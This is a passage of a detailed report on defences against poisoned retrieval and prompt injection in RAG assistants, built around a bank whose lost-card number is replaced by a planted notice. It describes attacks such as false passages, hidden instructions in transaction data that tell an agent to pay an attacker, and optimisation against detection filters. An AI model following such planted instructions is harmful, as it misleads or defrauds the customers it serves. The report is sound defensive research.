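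Rare topics have few genuine votes. If only one passage gives the lost-card number for the bank's branch in Jersey, that number leads by one vote, and a single planted passage can force a tie. In a data void, there may be no genuine votes at all. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee a right answer from the passages alone when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, since even a human reader couldn't. Average results can understate this weakness because an attacker can choose the questions with the least coverage.

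Attackers can also target more than one question. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 works on attacks cover attacks meant to have broad effects, such as changing the answers to many future questions. Only 2 of 56 works on defences address such attacks.

A recent true correction looks just like an attack. Suppose the bank really changes its number to 555-0177 and publishes one notice, but leaves online three older pages that list the disconnected number. The disconnected number wins the vote three to one. ReliabilityRAG keeps the three old pages, and Cordon-MAS gives the true notice the same risk score as the planted one. RAGSentinel would probably discard the true notice too, because it measures distance from the majority, and a true statement can be as far from the majority as a false one.

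This undermines one of the main reasons for using RAG. None of the experiments described above included a true correction, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this problem. The bank can avoid it by updating or withdrawing the old pages on the day the number changes, but no one has the authority to do that on the open web.

### What weighting by source adds

Equal votes favor whoever has the most pages, whereas a weighted vote gives more weight to sources that are harder to fake. If planted passages with a total weight of P displace genuine passages with a total weight of D, the right answer is safe when its weighted lead before the attack exceeds P + D. When every passage has a weight of 1, this is the same as the earlier 2k′ rule.

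Suppose the bank's assistant also searches the web, and the bank gives its own pages a weight of 1 and outside pages 0.1. Two planted web pages that would tie with two of the bank's pages under equal voting would lose by 2.0 to 0.2. But the weights apply only to passages that reach the context. Five planted pages that push out every genuine one would win with a total of 0.5, so the bank would also have to favour trusted sources during retrieval.

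Shen and colleagues weight passages by rank when choosing what the model reads. Their program draws two of 50 retrieved passages at random, with each passage given 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The model answers from that pair, and the process is repeated 20 times. The program then looks for the largest set of answers that don't contradict each other. The top passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs on average, while the passage ranked fiftieth has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of them. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, accuracy was 68.6% both without an attack and with the planted passage ranked last, but 60.8% with it ranked first.

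They also report that the method held up reasonably well with up to 40% of the passages corrupted. But the attacker in that test controlled the lowest-ranked passages. Under the weights from the main experiments, the bottom 20 of 50 passages have less than 4% of the total weight, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who controls the top-ranked passages.

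Researchers disagree about how far to trust rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank or on a document's date, because attackers can manipulate both. Xiang is an author of both papers. For the bank, the safest weights come from facts an outsider can't change, such as which department signed a page, although a stolen account would still defeat them.

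Weights can also let a true correction through. If the bank gives its official page of number changes a weight of 5, one notice there outvotes three old help pages. But anyone who took over that page could then outvote the rest of the corpus with a single false notice.

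## Does running the model again reveal a manipulated answer?

Running the model again can show that an answer was a guess or that it came from a planted instruction, but it seldom exposes a false fact in a retrieved passage. Unlike voting, which compares documents, this check compares two answers from the same model. The system changes one thing between runs and checks whether the answer changes too. It can keep the input the same and let only the random sampling vary, remove all the passages, hide the customer's request, or leave out a single passage.

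### Asking the same question ten times

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question and passages can produce different answers. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for catching hallucinations, uses this variation by generating several more answers from the same context and comparing each sentence of the original answer with them. If the other answers contradict a sentence, the model probably made it up, because a model that lacks a fact tends to produce a different claim each time.

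Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the spread of answers to one number. As *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, it groups answers by meaning, so "Call 555-0100" and "The lost-card line is 555-0100" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, the formula is:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. H is 0 nats (the unit for entropy with the natural logarithm) when all the answers agree. With ten answers, it can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

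Suppose the bank's system generates ten answers to the lost-card question. In the first case below, no passage contains a number and the model guesses. In the second, the model bases all ten answers on the planted notice.

| Case | Ten answers | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 555-0123 four times, 555-0188 three times, 555-0150 three times | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
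| Planted notice | 555-0199 ten times | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

If the bank blocks answers with an entropy above 0.5, it blocks the guess but delivers the attacker's number. SelfCheckGPT would also pass the number, because all ten answers support it. The genuine number would also score 0 on the clean corpus. Agreement between runs measures the model's confidence, and a planted page can make the model as confident as a genuine page can.

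A weaker attack is easier to catch. If the model gives the number in the notice in six runs out of ten and 555-0100 in the other four, the entropy is 0.67 and the bank holds the answer back. But a real change of number could split the answers in the same way if some old help pages were still online.

The closest evidence from poisoned systems is about uncertainty that models state in words. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that models replied "I don't know" more often with untouched passages than with adversarial ones. A likely reason is that untouched passages often don't contain the answer, while an attacker writes a passage that does. Refusals became more common in Fasolino's test, but the edits there were cruder. Checking for hesitation may therefore catch crude tampering but miss more careful edits.

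Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Semantic entropy requires 5 to 10 times as much as measuring the model's uncertainty about each token in a single run.

### Asking without the passages

The second run can be closed-book, meaning the model answers without the retrieved passages. The bank compares this answer with the one based on retrieval and treats a difference as a warning. The advantage over sampling is that an attacker who controls only documents can't affect the closed-book run.

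AstuteRAG, the reconciliation method that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, makes this comparison as part of producing the answer. The model first writes notes on the question from memory. It then sorts these notes and the retrieved passages into groups that agree or conflict, tracking the source of each text, and answers from the group that seems most reliable. In their tests, AstuteRAG protected some models far better than others.

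The comparison also works only if the model can answer from its training. For the lost-card question, the closed-book model may give no answer, which leaves nothing to compare. It may also guess, but the guess will differ from both 555-0100 and 555-0199.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions the bank receives each day concern its own fees, opening hours and phone numbers, and the model remembers none of these facts. A rule that blocks every answer without closed-book support would block all 600, while one that ignores missing support would let a planted notice through on any of them. The problem is most serious for the questions that most need retrieval, since operators add documents to supply facts the model lacks.

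The comparison can wrongly flag a correct answer when a fact has changed recently. If the bank's number changed after the model was trained, the closed-book answer may contain the old one, and a system that delivered that answer instead would give customers a disconnected number. The false page can also make both answers wrong if it was already online when the developer collected the training data.

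The comparison helps show where an answer came from. If the model gives 555-0199 only when it has the passages, the number probably came from them. The bank still has to check whether the passages are right.

### Hiding the user's request

A planted instruction can make a model do the same thing whatever the user asked. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use this to protect agents. Their detector runs the agent a second time on the same retrieved text, but with the user's request hidden. If the agent takes the same action anyway, the action probably came from the retrieved text. In symbols, a successful injection makes these two probabilities nearly equal:

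P(action | request, earlier steps, retrieved text) ≈ P(action | retrieved text)

Suppose the bank's assistant can also make payments, and a customer asks how much they spent last month. The description of one transaction contains a hidden instruction to send money to the attacker. The check then works as follows:

1. The normal run reads the transactions and proposes a payment to the attacker. The software doesn't execute it yet.
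2. The masked run receives the same transactions, but with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It also proposes a payment to the attacker.
3. The software stores every tool call from the masked runs, because the agent may follow the instruction at an earlier step there than in the normal run.
4. It converts the tool calls to embeddings and compares them. If the cosine similarity between a proposed call and a stored one exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent.

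Without the hidden instruction, the masked run would normally just write a summary, so the two runs would have no matching call. The check also doesn't flag an injection that works only in the masked run. If the normal run still adds up last month's spending, the customer gets the answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases for agents that handle banking, travel, workplace messages and office work. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The last column shows the results for MELON combined with a simple defence that repeats the user's request in the normal run.

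| | No defence | MELON | MELON with the request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, average of four attacks | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Attack succeeds, strongest attack | 51.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Agent completes the user's task under attack | 69.1% | 58.8% | 68.7% |
| Agent completes the user's task without an attack | 80.4% | 68.0% | 76.3% |

The second run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, although the two runs can happen in parallel. The false-positive rate was 9.3%, or nine of the 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks. They have a fair point about unverified instructions, but the check would still block the task for a customer whose to-do list is genuine.

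The paper's title calls the defence provable, a claim about a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral request. If the errors of the n runs are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity for harmless actions. With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, this gives about 0.0003. The paper gives 0.00018, which seems to be a slip. But all the runs use the same model and the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Also, 100 extra runs would be far too expensive for a help desk.

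MELON compares only tool calls, which is its most important limit for a RAG system. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it had missed across three models, and 48 of them worked through the written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Comparing the text as well made detection worse. With GPT-4o, the strongest attack then succeeded 17.3% of the time, because the two runs produced different text around the same malicious action.

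The bank could have its assistant return phone numbers through a tool call, as it did to get them signed. If a page then contains a hidden instruction to show customers 555-0199, both runs might make that call, and the software would then block it. The planted notice would probably still get through, because it contains no instruction. Without the customer's question, nothing prompts the model to display a phone number, so the masked run summarises the notice and makes no matching call.

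Masking can't easily detect false facts even in principle. A RAG answer is supposed to depend on both the question and the passages, and an answer based on a false passage depends on them in the same way as an answer based on a true one.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

A more precise test removes a single passage and keeps everything else. The influence of passage pᵢ on an answer a is the drop in the answer's probability when the model doesn't see that passage:

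influence(pᵢ) = P(a | q, all passages) − P(a | q, all passages except pᵢ)

The system scores the original answer once with all the passages and once with each passage missing, so it doesn't have to generate new answers. For the bank's five passages, that takes six calculations. Scoring needs the model's probabilities, which some providers don't supply. Unlike RobustRAG, which asks for a separate answer from each passage, this method lets the model read the remaining passages together.

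The table gives invented probabilities for four situations at the bank.

| Passage left out | Probability with it | Probability without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only planted notice, among three genuine passages with a number | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| The only page with the number for the Jersey branch | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| One of four genuine pages that agree | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
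| One of two planted notices that agree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The planted notice has high influence, but so does the genuine Jersey page, because a good source for a rare fact should determine the answer. A genuine notice of a changed number would also have high influence. Low influence doesn't prove that a source is genuine either, because two planted notices can each have little influence if removing one leaves the other to support the false number.

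A passage that strongly influences the answer is more suspicious when other passages contradict it. Cordon-MAS combines influence and contradiction in its risk score, so it also flags a recent correction that is true.

### Influential words that keep recurring

Instead of removing passages, a system can estimate the influence of each token. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a method called TRACE that does this before the model writes an answer. It uses a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in one token's embedding would affect the probability of a chosen output:

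influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens in a passage, and y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". For each passage, TRACE takes the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in several passages. A second stage repeats the calculation with each of these phrases as y and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur across passages.

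TRACE therefore looks for several planted texts that support the same answer. Chen and colleagues tested it on six small models against PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents and five retrieved passages per question. At its most sensitive setting, it detected over 90% of attacks for nearly every model. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, the check took just over a second per question.

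A more balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four passages at the first stage and three at the second. In a test on three of the models, it detected 88.1% of attacks and flagged 13.2% of clean retrievals. The false-positive rate rose to 39.2% (20 of 51 tests) on 17 clean sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. In 16 of those 20 tests, the suspicious phrase was the correct answer. The sample is small, but the method clearly has trouble when genuine passages agree.

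At the bank, the balanced setting could flag the clean corpus and miss the attack. On the clean corpus, 555-0100 appears in four passages and could trigger the alarm. After the attack, 555-0100 appears in three and 555-0199 in only one, so neither number recurs often enough to trigger it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on single-document attacks. They recommend TRACE as a first screening step, with further checks on whatever it flags.

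### Tracing a wrong answer after a complaint

Measuring a document's influence is more useful once somebody knows that the answer is wrong. If a customer calls 555-0199, reaches a fraudster, and reports the assistant's answer, the bank only has to determine which document caused that answer, not whether the answer is suspicious.

RAGForensics retrieves documents in batches and asks a language model which of them are poisoned, given the question and the wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin as an improvement, which instead measures each document's effect. RAGOrigin first narrows the search by ranking the corpus by similarity to the question and running the system separately on successive groups of five documents. It stops when half of the groups tested so far don't produce the wrong answer. In the bank's case, the first group contains the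 planted notice and produces 555-0199. If the second group doesn't produce that number, the search stops at ten documents.

RAGOrigin then gives each of these documents three scores:

- the similarity between its embedding and the question's
- how well a language model can predict the question after reading the document
- how well the same model can predict the wrong answer after reading the document and the question

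The last score measures a document's influence by supplying it alone, rather than by leaving it out of the full set. Leaving out one of two planted notices can fail to reveal its influence, because the other still makes 555-0199 likely. Supplying each notice alone avoids this problem. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the documents into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average as poisoned.

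Zhang and colleagues tested the tracing method against nine attacks, each with five planted texts per question. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed almost no planted ones. After they removed the flagged texts, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time on either dataset. Tracing each complaint took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost a small fraction of a cent in model fees.

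RAGForensics did about as well on attacks that planted a false answer. But on four attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on the same two question sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in those texts, which misled the model judging them.

Both methods work only if the complaint is correct. If a customer mistakenly reports 555-0100 as false, the genuine help pages will get the highest scores, because they are similar to the question and make that number likely. The bank might then delete its own correct pages, so somebody has to check the number before acting on the result. Tracing also comes too late for the customer who complained, though it can protect later customers.

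### Reading the model's internal state instead

Repeat runs take time and money, so some methods get the same evidence from a single run. A semantic entropy probe, for example, estimates semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a correlation of 0.82 between the probe's estimates and the values measured by sampling, with a delay of under a millisecond per token. But an accurate probe would also give a low estimate for a planted number that the model repeats with confidence.

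*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) tests directly for signs of poisoning in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded activations at every layer as the model finished reading the prompt, both when it went on to answer correctly from accurate passages and when it gave the attacker's answer from poisoned ones. They then trained a small network to place examples of the same kind close together. The method labels a new case by finding the closest of 100 known examples.

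Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It worked almost as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, as at the bank. On HotpotQA, it then caught 97.0% to 98.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 2.2% to 4.9% of correct ones. Classifying an answer took about two milliseconds.

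These are the best detection figures in this group, but it is unclear what the network has learned to recognise. It could be a conflict between the passages and the model's memory, the typical wording of planted texts, or something else. This matters for the bank because its model may have no memory of the right number, and a genuine notice of a change would belong to neither kind of training example. The five models were also small and are now old; the largest was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

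RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, so a bank that rents a closed model can't use it. Tan and colleagues suggest that model providers could run it themselves.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes the AV Filter, which uses attention weights. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. The filter adds up the attention each passage receives across the whole answer and converts the totals to percentages. If the percentages vary too much, it removes the passage with the most attention and recalculates them. The system then answers from the remaining passages.

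With ten passages and even attention, each passage would get 10% and the variance would be zero. If one passage got 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, the variance would be about 44. The researchers set the limit at 26.2, based on clean retrievals, so a single passage could receive about 25% before the filter removed it, if the other nine still shared the rest equally.

The table compares the filter with RobustRAG's keyword method on RealtimeQA. One of the ten passages came from PoisonedRAG. The researchers couldn't access GPT-4o's attention weights, so they ran Mistral-7B on the same text and used its attention weights instead.

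| Model | Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 72.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 56.0% | 55.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | AV Filter | 64.0% | 56.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | None | 69.8% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | RobustRAG | 64.2% | 62.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | AV Filter | 63.0% | 61.4% | 9.2% |

The filter loses less accuracy on clean passages than RobustRAG with Mistral-7B, but RobustRAG is slightly better on all three measures with GPT-4o, perhaps because the attention weights came from a different model. The filter lets the model read its passages together, so it should do better on questions that need facts from several documents.

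The underlying signal is weaker than it might appear from the table. A detector given one clean and one poisoned set of passages for the same question picked the poisoned set 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Attackers who optimised their text against the filter succeeded in up to 35% of attempts, but they needed full access to the system and up to about three hours of computation per question.

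Choudhary and colleagues claim only that attention is a convenient approximation of a passage's causal influence. The filter therefore has the same problem as leaving passages out. It assumes that at least two genuine passages support the right answer, and a lone correct source can attract so much attention that the filter removes it. For a customer in Jersey, that source could be the only page with the right number.

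## Can logical rules catch a wrong answer?

Logical rules can catch an answer that contradicts itself or breaks a rule the operator has written down, but not a false answer that fits all the other information available to the check. In the bank's case, a rule that every phone number must appear in the official directory stops 555-0199, while a test of whether the answer makes logical sense lets it through.

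### What it means for answers to be consistent

A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true at once. "The lost-card line is open all night" and "The lost-card line closes at six" can't both be true, so they are inconsistent. The statements in a consistent set can all be false.

Researchers test language models by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. The table gives four common tests.

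| Test | What it requires | Answers that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its denial can't both be true | "Yes" to "Is the line open at night?" and "yes" to "Is the line closed at night?" |
| Implication | If one claim guarantees another, accepting the first means accepting the second | Premium customers get free replacements and Ana is a premium customer, but Ana has to pay for hers |
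| Transitivity | If A exceeds B and B exceeds C, A exceeds C | A metal card costs more than a plastic one and a plastic one more than a virtual one, but the virtual one costs more than the metal one |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 555-0100 for "Which number do I call about a lost card?" and 555-0142 for "My card's gone, who do I ring?" |

Models have failed even simple versions of these tests. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B answered yes both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

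Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured logical consistency on 350 logic questions, each with four rewritten versions. One kind of rewriting is the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into the equivalent "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Other rewritings added a double negation, reversed the question, or put it in the passive voice.

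| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
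| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly every original question correctly but got at least one version wrong for about two questions in five. It handled the passive voice well, so its difficulty was mostly with the logic. More reasoning helped it a lot but did not change GPT-5.4's results. On questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with high reasoning replied "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and all 119 replies were wrong. These replies count as inconsistent, though they look more like excessive caution. Gu and Chen built the questions from templates, so the rates may differ for questions in ordinary language, and developers have since released newer models.

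Models also differ in how often they notice contradictions in what they read, which matters for transitivity. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models were given contradictory descriptions of the locations of invented places. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

None of these failures involved an attacker, so a bank that treated inconsistency as a sign of tampering would raise many false alarms. It would also miss the planted notice. A model that relies on the notice can give 555-0199 however the customer words the question, and answer no when asked whether 555-0100 is current. Its answers are then consistent, for the same reason that repeated samples agree.

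### Contradictions inside one answer

Tampering is more likely to show when it changes only part of an answer. Suppose the model writes a phone number twice and a relay changes only the first. The reply then contradicts itself: "Call 555-0199 to report a lost card. If you get cut off, call 555-0100 again."

A check needs a careful definition to separate a contradiction from an answer that properly gives two numbers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims as a contradiction only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, they can't both be true, and the answer withdraws neither. "Call 555-0100, or 555-0142 for a business card" passes because the conditions differ.

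Detectors find such contradictions only moderately well. On legal documents, *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that a natural-language-inference model caught 81.6% of self-contradictions, but only 37.3% of its alarms were correct. A language-model judge caught slightly fewer (76.3%), but 74.4% of its alarms were correct. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models did much worse, with accuracies between 0.6% and 45.6% on contradictions within a single document. They did better on contradictions between two documents.

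The bank can use ordinary code instead of a model to extract two phone numbers and check whether they differ. But if a relay replaces every copy of the number, the code will find no contradiction.

### Checking an answer with a solver

A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. It can check an answer against a written policy if someone has put both into formulas.

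Suppose the bank's policy says that a customer who reports a lost card within 24 hours is liable for at most 50 of any fraudulent spending. A customer reports after 10 hours and asks how much they will have to pay. The check works as follows:

1. The bank defines two variables: *hours*, the time between the loss and the report, and *liability*, the amount the customer pays.
2. It writes the policy as a rule: if hours ≤ 24, then liability ≤ 50.
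3. A language model translates the question into a premise, hours = 10, and the answer into a claim, such as liability = 200.
4. The solver tests whether the rule, the premise and the claim can all be true. If they can't, the answer contradicts the policy.
5. The solver then replaces the claim with its opposite and tests again. If the opposite can't be true, the claim must be, so the policy proves it.

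| Answer | Claim | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will pay 200" | liability = 200 | No | Yes | Contradicts the rule |
| "You will pay at most 50" | liability ≤ 50 | Yes | No | Follows from the rule |
| "You will pay 30" | liability = 30 | Yes | Yes, for example 40 | Possible but unproved |

The bank has to decide what to do with unproved answers. If it blocks only contradictions, an attacker can change the amount to 30 and get it delivered. If it demands proof, it also blocks true answers that depend on a rule nobody wrote down.

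The premises need to be checked separately for contradictions. If the translation said that the customer reported after both 10 and 72 hours, no situation could satisfy the premises, so neither a claim nor its opposite could be true alongside them. Step 5 alone would then count any answer as proven, including a wrong one.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service of this kind. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how an operator uploads a policy document, from which the software extracts variables and rules. The operator reviews and tests these before using them on live answers. Several language models translate each answer separately, and a solver compares the translations, which by default must all agree. Amazon calls the three results in the table above invalid, valid and satisfiable. The service only reports its findings,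 so the bank's own software has to block bad answers.

A solver can find exceptions that a language model overlooks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a park with a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. The total without credits is $35.75, and two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer valid. But the solver found that the senior could get in for $35.34 by buying 15 credits for $9, even though using credits reduces the discount.

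AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service's general release without naming the test behind the 99%. A paper that November, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported over 99% "soundness". The later version by An and colleagues defines this as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

The researchers started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers depend on conditions. To make invalid answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory ones. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones. They checked each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, using rules that no human had reviewed.

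| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 366 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. But the service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers and failed to approve the other 962. A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this data. The miss rate is more informative: 10 of 558 wrong answers got through, or 1.8%. The false-positive rate, counting every valid answer that the service didn't approve, was 85.1%. (The paper uses "false positive" the other way round, for a wrong approval.)

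In November 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The paper doesn't support that wording, since only 14.9% of correct responses were detected.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that, in a regulated industry, a wrong approval does more harm than sending a good answer back for revision or to a human. That is reasonable for a loan decision, but a customer with a missing card may not want to wait. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. On policies from six businesses, letting a model revise rejected answers raised the share of answers the service approved from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

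In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, human review of the rules raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none out of 18. The review took several hours, and only about a third of the test questions were kept separate from it.

All these figures come from the vendor, Amazon, where nearly all the authors work. The modified question set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. They can try the service, but few have published their attempts. In tecRacer's blog post *The cure?* (2025), the same questions produced different results on different runs. A blog post can't establish an error rate, but the variation is plausible because language models do the translation.

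### A directory, a range and a date

The lost-card phone number needs a much simpler check than a solver, because only its exact digits matter. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises against using the service to test raw text character by character and recommends ordinary code instead.

The bank can use the register of official numbers described earlier as its directory. Its code extracts every phone number from the finished answer, removes spaces and hyphens, and blocks the answer if a number, such as 555-0199, isn't listed. This works whether the number came from a planted notice, a poisoned memory, a hidden instruction or a relay, as long as the check runs after the change.

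The directory also has to record what each number is for. Otherwise, the business line, 555-0142, would pass the check even in an answer to a personal customer. A safer design has the model choose an entry, such as "lost card, personal", and lets the software fill in the digits. The model could still choose the wrong entry, but it could not give a number outside the directory.

Other simple rules catch less, because a false value can satisfy them.

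| Rule | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format: a phone number has seven digits | 555-019 | 555-0199 |
| Range: liability is between 0 and 50 for a report within 24 hours | 500 | 45 |
| Date: a fee must come from a page in force today | A fee from the 2023 leaflet | A false fee on a page dated today |
| Unit: the reporting deadline is in hours | "Within 24 days" | "Within 48 hours" |

These rules take very little compute and don't depend on a model's judgment. But if the bank knows the exact value, it should compare the answer with that value instead of a range.

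### RAGShield's comparison across sources and time

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) saves the time of writing down every fee and rate by hand by building a list of values from the documents. The software looks for dollar amounts and percentages and records each as a claim with four parts: the subject, a qualifier, the value and the unit. One claim might be (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars). If three sources give 15,000 and a new document gives 15,500, the software blocks the new passage and supplies one with the agreed value.

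A second test uses a calendar. US tax amounts normally take effect on 1 January, after an announcement in October or November, so the test would flag a change in April. Because the software can check whether an update is due, this partly addresses the problem of voting defences rejecting true corrections. An attacker could still avoid the flag by waiting until an update is due.

Comparing the values directly can catch changes that defences based on embeddings can miss. When Patil changed a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the cosine similarity between the two passages was still 0.9998. An embedding mostly reflects a passage's topic, so changing an amount barely alters it.

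The main test used 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, the IRS. RAGShield caught all 430 altered amounts, while 81.6% got past a check based on embeddings. But Patil altered only values that appeared in at least two places. These made up 86 of the 199 distinct entries in the list, so the test didn't measure whether RAGShield would catch changes to the others. Attackers who knew the method got 43 of 139 altered values through, each time because the software failed to recognise the value.

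The false-alarm test is also weak. RAGShield flagged none of 100 genuine passages, but these came from Wikipedia and contained no government figures, so the software had nothing to compare. The bank would need to know how often RAGShield flags genuine passages that contain amounts.

RAGShield could work for the bank's fees and interest rates if most of the sources are honest. It doesn't cover phone numbers, and they don't change on a yearly schedule. It checks passages before the model reads them, so it wouldn't detect a number that the model or a relay changed later.

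### False facts that break no rule

A solver can reject 555-0199 only if the number conflicts with its rules. The attacker claims in the notice that the bank has changed its number, which is possible. If the system's only other facts are about opening hours and fees, the false number contradicts none of them.

*Less but Sufficient* (2026) measured how often this happens with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. The check tested whether the answer followed from the facts selected for the model. When the researchers substituted a false link or object, the system gave a wrong answer that the check missed on 97.9%, 41.1% and 43.1% of the altered questions in three datasets. A consistency check could judge a fact only if a second chain of facts connected the same two things, and few facts had such a chain. A consistency check usually can't judge the lost-card number either,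 because nothing else the bank publishes depends on its digits.

Most questions also aren't covered by written rules. The bank can formalise its liability limit, but probably not its advice on whether to cancel a card that may only be misplaced. Amazon's service ignores text that its variables don't cover. Suppose the assistant writes "You will pay at most 50. Call 555-0199." The service can find the first sentence valid without checking the phone number in the second. AWS advises operators to treat untranslated text as a warning sign.

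### Mistakes in translation

The solver's reasoning is reliable, but its result is only as accurate as the translation. Suppose the customer writes, "I called 10 hours after I noticed my card was gone." The policy counts hours from the loss, which might have been three days earlier. If the translation sets hours to 10, the solver correctly proves that the liability is at most 50, and the customer gets the wrong answer.

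Translating the policy into rules can also introduce errors. In the Ryanair test, one passage said that people who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and a later passage listed exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The software turned both passages into rules without connecting them. When an answer correctly said that a passenger who was refused boarding could get a refund, the service classified the situation as impossible.

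In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a way to find such errors. A model translates the text into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals a mistake, but equivalence is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because both versions can contain the same misunderstanding. They warn against safety-critical use without expert review. Amazon's comparison of several translations has the same weakness, because all the models could misread "10 hours after I noticed" as the time since the loss.

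### Who can edit the rules

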